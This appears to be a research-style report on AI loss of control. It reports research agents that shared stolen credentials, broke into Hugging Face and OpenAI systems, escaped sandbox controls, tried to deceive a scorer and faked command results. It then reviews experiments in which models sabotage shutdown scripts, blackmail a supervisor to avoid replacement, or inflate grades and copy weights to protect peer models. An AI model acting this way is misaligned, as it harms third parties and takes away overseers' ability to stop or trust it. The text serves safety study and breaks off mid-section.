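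Many of the agents that did were stuck. ExploitGym's creators think some of its 898 tasks are impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the target programs. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained each flag, so they could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read a research paper about ExploitGym and expected its scorer to make this check, so hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive it.

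The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Agents were looking there for records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, described the aim as obtaining test solutions (OpenAI, 2026), but Wijk and colleagues judge that information about the scorer mattered more. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely, and an agent looking through old records might have wanted either solutions or information about the scorer.

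On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The next day, agents made Hugging Face's servers disclose more credentials and then run the agents' commands. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to other parts of the system and downloaded four private code repositories.

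The message board allowed an agent's work to continue after its run ended. The agent that founded the main board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then gave hundreds of assignments to others. If an operator had stopped only the founder, its successor could still have continued the project.

The agents did not seem particularly concerned with their own survival. Some risked failing their tasks, or crashed their own runs, to gather information for the others. One with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment, but agreed after other agents pressed it. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues describe, the agents mostly worked towards a passing score, for themselves or others. This is weak support for theories of pre-emptive resistance, in which a system acts to avoid being switched off.

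Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. An AI search of the records found only three to six agents that considered reporting the activity to a person, and none reported it, so OpenAI could not have relied on the agents to report each other.

The agents had their own stop signals, using "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after another vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). But the signals worked only if other agents chose to follow them. One agent announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Another paused because it thought an attack was unauthorised, then continued when an agent with no authority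 over Hugging Face posted "GO".

### Hugging Face's lockout

The attack weakened considerably before anyone is known to have tried to stop it. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at once, including all 11 that an AI analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The cause is unknown. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process stopped them, since the agents had not discussed running out of budget at the same time.

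Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. It also asked Modal, a cloud-computing company, to cut them off from a customer's sandbox that they had been using as a base for the attack. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems and begun reconstructing it with open-source AI models before its security team and OpenAI's made contact. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

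Hugging Face could block the agents without knowing whose they were, because cancelling stolen credentials works against any intruder that depends on them. Knight Capital's staff could likewise have cut off their router without first finding the fault. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, where Hugging Face had no authority to stop them.

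Wijk and colleagues found a few records of agents encountering the lockout. One agent took an error message to mean that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another found that a credential had stopped working and told the others that this line of attack would no longer work. A third considered creating a new credential for a different service, then also waited. None of these agents retaliated, but there are too few examples to establish how the rest behaved.

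On the same day, agents turned back to Artifactory and regained administrator access. The lockout may have contributed to the shift, but activity against Hugging Face had already been falling for a day.

### From the first alert to the last known copy

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts, though nobody yet connected the activity to Hugging Face.

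Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's storage, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. They also took control of one of the underlying machines. Three minutes before the stop began, agents completed one of the hacking challenges that OpenAI had set.

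OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after discovering that an attacker had taken them. During its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service.

The stronger measures came in stages. On 20 July OpenAI stopped new ExploitGym runs from starting. Responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI first blocked all outgoing network access from its research sandboxes and later removed Artifactory from that environment.

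These steps dealt with the evaluation and the agents' routes out of it, but the research model could still run elsewhere in the company. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model's family and locked the weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and running of the research model and others derived from it. On 28 July the company announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model.

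The next day OpenAI found another checkpoint from the same family and shut it down. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights, and developers can make many during training. This one was getting little use, which may explain why the earlier search missed it. OpenAI owned the computers and had full authority over the model, yet it took ten days from the alert to shut down the last checkpoint it has reported.

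The incident does not meet the definition of loss of control in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, because OpenAI regained control within days and neither it nor Hugging Face has described the cost of doing so as extreme. It would probably count under the EU's Code of Practice, whose definition includes temporary failures to direct a model reliably. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

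### What earlier agents left behind

Some of the agents that broke into OpenAI's systems on 19 July were running on a different internal model, in a separate evaluation. They found secret key material and code that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. They used them to create new administrator credentials.

OpenAI reports that on 13 July agents stole the signing key that Artifactory uses to recognise valid credentials. Ending the earlier runs and deleting their accounts would not have been enough, because a later run, or anyone else who found the key, could use it to create another account. OpenAI also had to replace the key and find wherever agents had stored copies of it.

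This episode shows what a clean-up has to include, even though OpenAI had not yet noticed the theft and so had not attempted one. Wijk and colleagues mention a similar inheritance on the message board, where a new group of agents found the old messages after 13 July and adopted a method for proving who had written each one.

The rebuild of 6 July had avoided this problem because OpenAI's staff erased the old message board, without realising how important it was. New agents had no old messages to read, but they began communicating again within two days.

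### Did the repair push agents to a new route?

The repair might have prompted the agents to find another way to communicate, or they might have found one anyway because of what the model had learned in training. The difference matters to operators because a partial stop that prompts a system to find a workaround could leave them worse off than before.

There is some evidence that agents adapted to obstacles. The old message board used ordinary files, but after OpenAI restricted access, the new ones used other features of Artifactory. Early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed, but agents found a way through on 8 July. On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, which clearly led the agent to look for another route, and it got round the controls through Artifactory.

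But the agents that created the new boards came from new runs and had not lost the old board themselves. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report that these agents knew about the repair. On 8 July, agents separately created two boards about five hours apart. The agent that created the later, more popular board did not know about the earlier one. It had decided that its task was impossible, noticed other agents using Artifactory, and realised it could ask them for help. An agent with an impossible task and access to a shared service might have had the same idea even without the repair.

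OpenAI also found evidence that the research model had learned such habits in training. It reviewed one of the training runs that produced the model and found that the model probed computer systems outside the task more often as training progressed. Serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data between agents, also rose sharply.

Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. In one task, OpenAI told an agent to create a social media post with a particular update time, but the software had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly. It received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI says the agents behind the 8 July message board had been trained while the unauthorised board and internet access were available.

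The evidence therefore suggests that learned behaviour was the main cause and that the repair affected which route the agents took. The impossible tasks also gave the agents a reason to communicate, and the shared service gave them an opportunity. OpenAI restarted the evaluation without changing any of these conditions.

The repair probably did not make the agents' actions more harmful. Without it, they would have kept the administrator access they had gained in June. Agents tried to regain it on 9 July but did not succeed until 13 July. The repair may have done harm indirectly by making a restart seem safe, but in that case the fault lies in the decision to restart, because OpenAI could have made the same repair and kept the evaluations off.

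Researchers could test these explanations more directly by running versions of the model from before and after the relevant training, with and without the repair. Locking the weights reduced the danger but made these tests difficult. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

### How far the evidence goes

The outside investigation provides little independent evidence about OpenAI's decisions. It covered 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records came from 7 July or later. Wijk and colleagues saw only one record from before the 6 July rebuild, which makes it hard to compare agents before and after the repair. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, the earlier incidents in training or the later attacks on OpenAI's own network. Wijk and colleagues also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication.

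The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, although they used about $400,000 of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they describe.

The records were too long for people to read in full, so AI agents did much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the analysing agents made errors and sometimes described events too charitably. For example, an attacking agent had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysing agent did not make the deception clear. The researchers saw no sign that the analysing agents had lied deliberately, but could not rule it out.

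The message count is more reliable than the account of the agents' motives because the researchers had a copy of the main message board. OpenAI estimated that the board contained at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory. The account of the motives depends more on how AI systems interpreted long and often obscure passages of reasoning.

In at least 96 of the records, or about 7 per cent, an agent also faked the result of a command. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, run as a step towards fooling the scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors saw. It may have been describing different records, but operators investigating an incident cannot assume that an agent's log is accurate.

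### The pauses in August

By late August, OpenAI had extended its pauses beyond the research model to its latest models intended for release. It had paused their reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models earn rewards for completing tasks, and staff used the time to test and strengthen security. On 26 August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it conducted smaller runs to examine the models' behaviour.

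The conditions for restarting were broader than on 7 July. In July OpenAI resumed its tests after fixing the weaknesses it had found in Artifactory. In August it also wanted evidence about the models themselves before starting its largest run. Some other research was slowly resuming with tighter network controls. OpenAI now required an AI to monitor the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It acknowledged that this work had been costly and had delayed its research.

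OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach. However, the company had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting the same kinds of behaviour, so they may be less effective against new kinds. The alert of 27 June also shows that detection is not enough if staff can recognise the problem and still let the run continue.

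OpenAI's 30-minute rule addresses this by making a pause the default after the most severe alerts. The June alert was genuine, so the rule would have required a pause if the monitors had rated it severe enough. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve its restart, and it plans automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and then asking for help or stopping safely. During ExploitGym, an agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating. The new training gives agents a reason to stop before they start looking for a way out of the sandbox.

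## Experiments in which models face shutdown or replacement

The accounts of the Hugging Face attack reveal little about how an agent would react if it learned that someone planned to shut it down, but researchers have tested this in laboratory experiments. They give a model a task, let it discover that continuing will lead to its own shutdown or another model's, and record whether it interferes. In these experiments, shutdown resistance means any behaviour that prevents or delays a shutdown, whatever the cause. A model that disables a shutdown script so that it can finish a set of maths problems is resisting, even if it has no wish to survive.

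### Palisade's arithmetic test

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known of these experiments. It gave models a series of simple maths problems on a computer they operated by typing commands, and they had to request each new problem with a command. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its next request would run a script that shut the machine down. The model could make the request and leave its task unfinished, or tamper with the script and carry on.

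For its first results, from May 2025, Palisade told the models in advance to allow the shutdown and ran each one 100 times. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reported that OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown script in 12 runs, o3 in seven and o4-mini in one. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI allowed every shutdown when given this instruction.

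Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade later extended the test to thirteen models. The philosopher David Thorstad summarises their published results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). When the researchers said nothing about allowing a shutdown, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Asking the models in the user's message to allow it cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the message added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2 per cent only when the message put the shutdown above every other instruction.

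### When stricter wording raised resistance

Those figures suggest that a firmer order can overcome resistance, but it did not work on every model. Palisade told models that they "MUST" allow the shutdown and that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported that resistance then fell in most models but rose from 93 to 97 per cent in Grok 4.

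The rise is small but probably real, and Grok 4 was already resisting nearly every time. Chance would rarely produce a gap of four points if each rate comes from 1,000 runs, the number Palisade used for each condition in its published study.

Grok 4 resisted 97 per cent of the time in the Live Science report and 2 per cent in Thorstad's, though the instruction was almost the same. This difference is harder to explain, but the position of the instruction may be the reason. A model usually receives standing instructions from the developer, known as the system prompt, as well as messages from the user. Thorstad's low rates are for an instruction in the user's message. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, notes that writing the duty to allow shutdown into the system prompt made most models more likely to resist. If the Live Science figures come from tests that put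 the instruction in the system prompt, the two reports agree, but neither report confirms that they do.

The effect of position is surprising because models are supposed to give the system prompt priority over anything the user types, so a developer who wanted the strongest possible shutdown rule would naturally put it there. Operators therefore cannot assume that a more forceful or more official instruction will work better, and they should test both the wording and its position on the model they use.

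Palisade's result is weaker evidence about escalation during an incident. The researchers fixed the wording before each run and never gave a sterner order to a model that was already resisting. Grok 4's higher rate therefore does not show that it reacted to pressure by resisting more.

### The dispute over ambiguous instructions

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought the test itself was confusing. The user had asked the model to finish the maths problems and also to accept a shutdown that would make this impossible, and the model was not told which request mattered more.

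The team built its own version of the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. It counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was the request that triggered the shutdown.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
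| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and it should keep requesting tasks | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down now that the task is finished | 100% |

Gemini often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work, which Palisade would not have counted as resistance, so the 7 per cent in the top row does not mean that it sabotaged the other 93 per cent of runs. An order to stop can fail simply because the model doesn't know which action counts as stopping. In some runs under an earlier wording, Gemini did nothing, apparently because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown. The researchers fixed that by telling it to keep requesting tasks.

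OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied with the clear instructions in every one of 500 runs, whether or not the researchers threatened to replace them. Google DeepMind concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did. Gemini's written reasoning also supported this explanation. In 89 per cent of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply despite an advance warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

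A commenter on the post objected that the original instruction was hardly ambiguous, arguing that a student who had agreed to give up their pen if someone came for it during a quiz would not hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that the model was more like a player in an escape room. If a voice announced that picking up the key would end the game early, the player might reasonably treat the announcement as part of the game.

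It is plausible that Gemini treated the shutdown as an escape-room puzzle, but this is not very reassuring, because an agent that mistook a real shutdown for a puzzle would do the same damage as one that wanted to survive. Google DeepMind accepts this and classes the problem as a risk of accidents caused by unclear instructions.

According to Live Science, Palisade replied that ambiguity and survival behaviour "can't be the whole explanation", because some models still resisted after it had clarified the instructions. Palisade thought the most likely cause was reinforcement learning, which may have taught some models to prioritise finishing a task over following instructions carefully. The two groups disagree less than press coverage implied. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, for example, presented the results as a sign that models could be developing "survival drives", but neither group claims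 that the maths test shows such a drive.

Some models still showed some resistance under Palisade's clearest wording, but none of the three models Google DeepMind tested resisted under its own clearest wording. Palisade's wording also worked less well than Google DeepMind's when Google DeepMind tried it in its own version of the test.

An independent check supports both sets of findings for one model. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a one-week project by a participant in an AI safety course, who ran Palisade's code on o4-mini 100 times in each condition. The model resisted in about 15 per cent of runs when the system prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, compared with 23.4 per cent in Palisade's study. It never resisted with Google DeepMind's wording.

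A model that never resists shutdown in a test may still do so occasionally. If it never resists in 100 runs, its true rate of resistance could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent, and after 1,000 such runs it could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. At that lower rate, a company that stopped agents 100,000 times a year would meet resistance about 300 times, assuming its agents behaved as they did in the test.

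Thorstad gives further reasons for caution: Palisade studied a single task, nothing in it could cause significant harm, and most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4. But Grok 4 accounted for most of it only when the operator had written a shutdown instruction. Without one, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted most of the time.

### Threats of replacement in a fictional company

In Palisade's test, the model could only interfere with a script, but Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" gave models a chance to act against a person. The study placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the models could send emails on their own and read sensitive information.

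In the scenario that attracted the most attention, the emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. It did so in 96 of 100 runs when the company's new direction also conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions.

That version put two pressures on the model at once, so Anthropic's researchers also tested them separately. Some models used blackmail when they faced replacement, even though their goals did not conflict with the company's. Others leaked confidential documents to a competitor when the company changed its goals but did not threaten to replace them. With neither pressure, such behaviour nearly disappeared. An operator could therefore provoke an agent without planning to shut it down, by telling it that the company no longer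 wants the goal it was instructed to pursue.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers attributed the blackmail and similar behaviour largely to prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the goal, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. Without such language, the risk that a model would scheme to preserve itself fell to almost nothing. The researchers added that businesses almost never write such prompts. This is hard to reconcile fully with Anthropic's finding that a threat of replacement could be enough by itself to cause such behaviour, but both groups found that small changes to the scenario made a large difference.

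Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. If models behave better when they suspect a test, laboratory results could understate the danger. But the researchers did not control what the model believed. In some runs, the same factor may have led it both to call the situation real and to treat blackmail as a serious option. The model's stated beliefs may also not reflect what determined its behaviour.

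Anthropic said it had not seen agentic misalignment in real use of Claude, but broader searches have found misbehaviour outside laboratories. Rogelberg cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found 698 cases among 180,000 transcripts (about 0.4 per cent) from October 2025 to March 2026 in which AI systems went against users' intentions or acted covertly or deceptively. The count covers far more than resistance to shutdown.

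The published scenarios no longer seem to elicit harmful behavior from newer models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tests a way of prompting models to reason about ethics, reran Anthropic's blackmail and espionage scenarios. Every model clearly refused to leak documents to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario, they refused or gave hedged answers, some of which were cut off by the length limit during what looked like a refusal.

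These refusals are difficult to interpret because the scenarios had been public for about a year. Developers may have fixed the underlying problem, or may only have trained their models to handle these particular scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public ones.

### Models whose work would shut down another model

Operators also use AI models to monitor and grade other models, so the decision to stop one model may depend on an honest report from another. In 2026, researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested whether seven models would report honestly. According to Kahn, they placed each model in a fictional company called OpenBrain and gave it a task that, if done properly, would lead to another model's shutdown. The model learned from company records how well the two had worked together, and nobody asked it to protect the other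 model.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication of the study, describes six scenarios. Two asked the model to grade another model's work, which was poor enough to require shutting that other model down. A third was similar but also gave the model access to the settings that controlled the shutdown. A fourth compared how the model behaved when it believed people were monitoring it and when it did not. The last two involved clearing a server that the company was about to close, where the other model's weights were among the files that would be lost.

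All seven models protected the other model to some extent. Some inflated its grades, turned off the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another machine. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 per cent of runs when the records described a good working relationship, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97 per cent of runs. These were the highest rates in the study. Models protected the other model less when the records described it as uncooperative.

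Claude Haiku 4.5 usually objected openly. It refused to do work that would lead to the other model's shutdown, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the model deserved an appeal. An operator can deal with an open refusal much more easily than with a false grade. The refusal delays the shutdown, but the operator knows about it and can give the job to someone else. When the grade is false, the operator lacks the information that would have led them to consider a shutdown.

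Some models also responded differently to their own shutdown when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of runs on average when it had information about another model, compared with 1 per cent when it did not.

Google DeepMind's explanation for the blackmail results does not fit this study well. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley research, told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing the task. Confusion about the instructions does not explain Kimi K2.5's behaviour well either. In the replication, an AI classifier judged that in 99 per cent of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, the model recognised that its action conflicted with its instructions and then justified it.

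Ordinary caution might explain some of the copying, since a careful technician might back up an irreplaceable file before wiping a server, whatever the instructions said. But it would not explain why models did more to protect peers they had reason to trust.

The replication tested five of the models and confirmed this effect of trust in most scenarios, although the exact rates were less stable. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The Berkeley team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had changed the model without renaming it. An operator who relies on a published test of a commercial model may therefore be relying on a test of an earlier version. It is also unclear how many runs the replication used, because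 the text gives 50 per combination and an appendix gives 100.

The replication's most useful addition was a comparison with a human colleague. In tests on four models, the replicators kept the working history the same but replaced the AI system with an employee who would lose their job after a low score. The models protected people and AI systems to a similar extent. This suggests a general reluctance to harm a colleague, rather than the "AI solidarity" that the Berkeley researchers had raised as a possibility. Such reluctance would still be a problem in a model that an operator uses to decide when to stop other AI systems.

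Training may change how the behaviour appears without removing it. The replicators tested one small model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of training. Its rates for four kinds of misbehaviour added up to about 16 percentage points at the first stage and 15 at the last. Weight copying fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, while behaving better only when monitored rose from 0.7 to 5.0. If larger models change in the same way, a developer who tested only for weight copying would think training had mostly solved the problem.

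The Berkeley team also ran the weight-copying scenarios in software that companies use to build real agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied the weights often. This makes it less likely that an artificial testing environment caused the copying, although the company and the other model were still fictional.

### Stop requests to current models

Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models in October 2026. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents doing programming work and observed how each model responded. The recordings came from two standard sets of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. They used 50 recordings from each source, six versions of the request and ten points of interruption, for a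 total of 63,000 requests across the seven models.

In earlier tests, models could not confirm that a stop request was genuine. An agent reads files and web pages that anyone might have written, and an attacker could hide an order in one of them. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the models check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator.

With this check available, the models disobeyed 0.8 per cent of requests on SWE-bench, 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat and 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, at 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent on all three.

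GPT-5.6 Sol also powered some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, with its usual safeguards turned off. A model can therefore be very good at stopping when asked and still do serious harm before anyone asks.

On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the disobedient responses came after the model had checked the request's signature and found it genuine. Models often said that they wanted to finish or submit their work. Kimi K3 treated one order to stop as a reason to hurry. The request told it to stop because it had used 95 per cent of its budget, and the model wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

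Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In another experiment, they hid a false stop request in data that the agents read, and the right response was to ignore it. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Disobeyed a genuine request, signature check available | Disobeyed a genuine request, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
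| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The models that were most obedient when they could not verify a stop request were also the easiest for an impostor to stop. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine requests when it could not verify them, but it also ignored all but one of the false ones. Its disobedience could reflect sensible suspicion more than resistance to being stopped. Training a model to obey anything that looks like a stop order would make it easy to sabotage, so an operator who wants reliable obedience needs a way to prove who is giving the order.

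The reason given for the stop also mattered. Without the signature check, models on Terminal-Bench disobeyed the budget warning 31 per cent of the time, but an emergency halt from a human overseer only 3 per cent. But with the check available, models disobeyed least in all three sets of recordings when told that the team that wanted the work had cancelled it.

In the tests without a check, the agent continued with its task in 77 per cent of disobedient responses without registering a refusal or a request for delay. An operator watching only for refusals would have missed most of the disobedience and might have assumed that the order had worked.

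The sessions from SWE-chat also reduce the problem of models recognising a test. Two other AI models estimated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. After the stop request, their average estimate was about 0.95 or higher for the standard tasks and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Their estimate for a separate set of real sessions was similar, at 0.81. Because these estimates came from other models, they do not establish what the models under test believed.

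*ShutdownMod* measures only what happens after a request arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent could manipulate its operator into never making the request and still get a perfect score. They also tested only goals that came from the user's task. A model that had acquired an unwanted goal in training might have a stronger reason to resist.

### What happens after the first refusal

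Operators in these experiments rarely get to respond to what the model does. When a model disables Palisade's script, nobody then cuts off its network access. Anthropic's fictional supervisor cannot reply to the blackmail. *ShutdownMod* blocks the agent's commands and ends the trial after the model responds, though it gives the model another turn if it asks to check the signature. The researchers can therefore compare models, or different ways of announcing a shutdown, but not the effects of different operator responses.

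*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent runs commands to check the condition of a server and, after the first or second command, receives an order to halt. The researchers count how many more commands it runs and note whether its final message mentions the order. The experiment involves only one order, and the agent's task is only to read information.

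*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) comes closest to studying a sequence of moves. Six models carried out tasks on websites while a user added to, revised or withdrew the original request. The websites kept the changes an agent had already made, so the agent had to deal with its own half-finished work. Agents often continued on outdated assumptions or failed to update the website to match the new request. Further messages from the user generally helped, but the improvement was uneven and sometimes unstable.

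This is useful evidence that a correction can go wrong even when the agent doesn't resist it. It doesn't show how an agent would respond to an operator trying to end its work, because nobody threatened the agents with shutdown or gave them a reason to oppose the user.

A direct test of escalation would begin with an agent that had already ignored an order to stop, in a simulated company where it could do measurable damage. Researchers could then randomly choose whether to repeat the order, remove one of the agent's tools, cut off all its access or leave it alone. They would need the runs without intervention to tell whether each intervention reduced or increased the damage. In half of the runs, they could also let the agent read the staff's messages about their next steps, to see whether it acted before the staff did.

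## When the threat of shutdown gives a system reason to act first

An agent that learns of its shutdown in advance may be able to resist it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when such an agent would do better to resist than to comply. The answer depends heavily on the agent's goals, and nobody knows how well the theory's assumptions fit real AI models.

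### A machine that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that has a reason to leave its off switch alone. A robot wants whatever is best for a person but is unsure how much an action it is considering would help or harm her. It can act at once, bypassing the switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, which means telling her its plan and waiting for her to allow it or press the switch.

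Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its three choices then have these average values:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to a perfect judge: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to the person is best because she has information the robot lacks. If she presses the switch, the action would have been harmful, so a robot whose goal is to benefit her loses nothing by stopping. This holds only if her decision depends on the value of the action. The robot would not benefit from a switch that lightning might trip at random.

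The benefit of deferring disappears when the robot is certain. If it knows the action is worth +10, acting at once and deferring to a human who never makes mistakes both give 10. But if the human has a one-in-ten chance of pressing the switch by mistake, deferring is worth only 9 on average, and the robot does better by disabling the switch.

Human error can also make an uncertain robot unwilling to defer. In the original example, if the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 14*e*. If she errs more than about 43 per cent of the time, the robot prefers to switch itself off, which is unhelpful but safe. A more optimistic robot is more dangerous. If it puts the chance of +10 at 0.9 and of −20 at 0.1, acting at once is worth 7, and it will bypass the switch if she errs more than about 18 per cent of the time.

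A system would sometimes be right to bypass its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. Their calculations assume that people err mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called their assumptions typically unrealistic and extended their result to any pattern of belief and human error. It found that five statistics are enough to determine what the robot will do.

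### A machine with the wrong goal

Carey (2017) objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the argument relies on programmers having described the machine's goal correctly, but people need an off switch most when the programmers have made a mistake.

In Carey's example, an action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the action is worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. In one machine in ten, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus, so the machine values the action at either 2 or 54. Both are higher than the 0 it would get for shutting down. The faulty machine can learn θ from an order to stop, but it cannot learn of the programming error, so it carries on. This leads to disaster in one case in 20, an average loss of 2.5 per case, which is more than the 2 that the action could gain.

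Programmers could instead hard-code the machine to stop on command, whatever it calculates. This worked in Carey's example until he gave the machine a way to avoid situations where the command was available. He then offered it a large reward for shutting down, but it shut down even when it was working properly. He also tried to make it indifferent to shutdown by setting the reward for stopping equal to what it expected to gain by continuing. That failed if avoiding the command brought even a tiny benefit.

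Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger compare an incorrigible system to an employee crafty enough to defeat every attempt to fire them. Carey uses four conditions from earlier research: a corrigible system should stop when someone presses its shutdown button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to press the button itself, and create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.

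A machine is also limited in what it can learn about people's goals by watching them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that if an action would be best under either of two goals, seeing even a perfectly rational person take that action cannot make the machine certain which goal she has. For example, an operator might let an agent continue because she approves of its whole plan, or only because the next step is harmless.

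### The pre-emption calculation

Now suppose that an agent has a goal its operator does not share, and learns that the operator plans to shut it down. It can compare the value of complying with the value of resisting:

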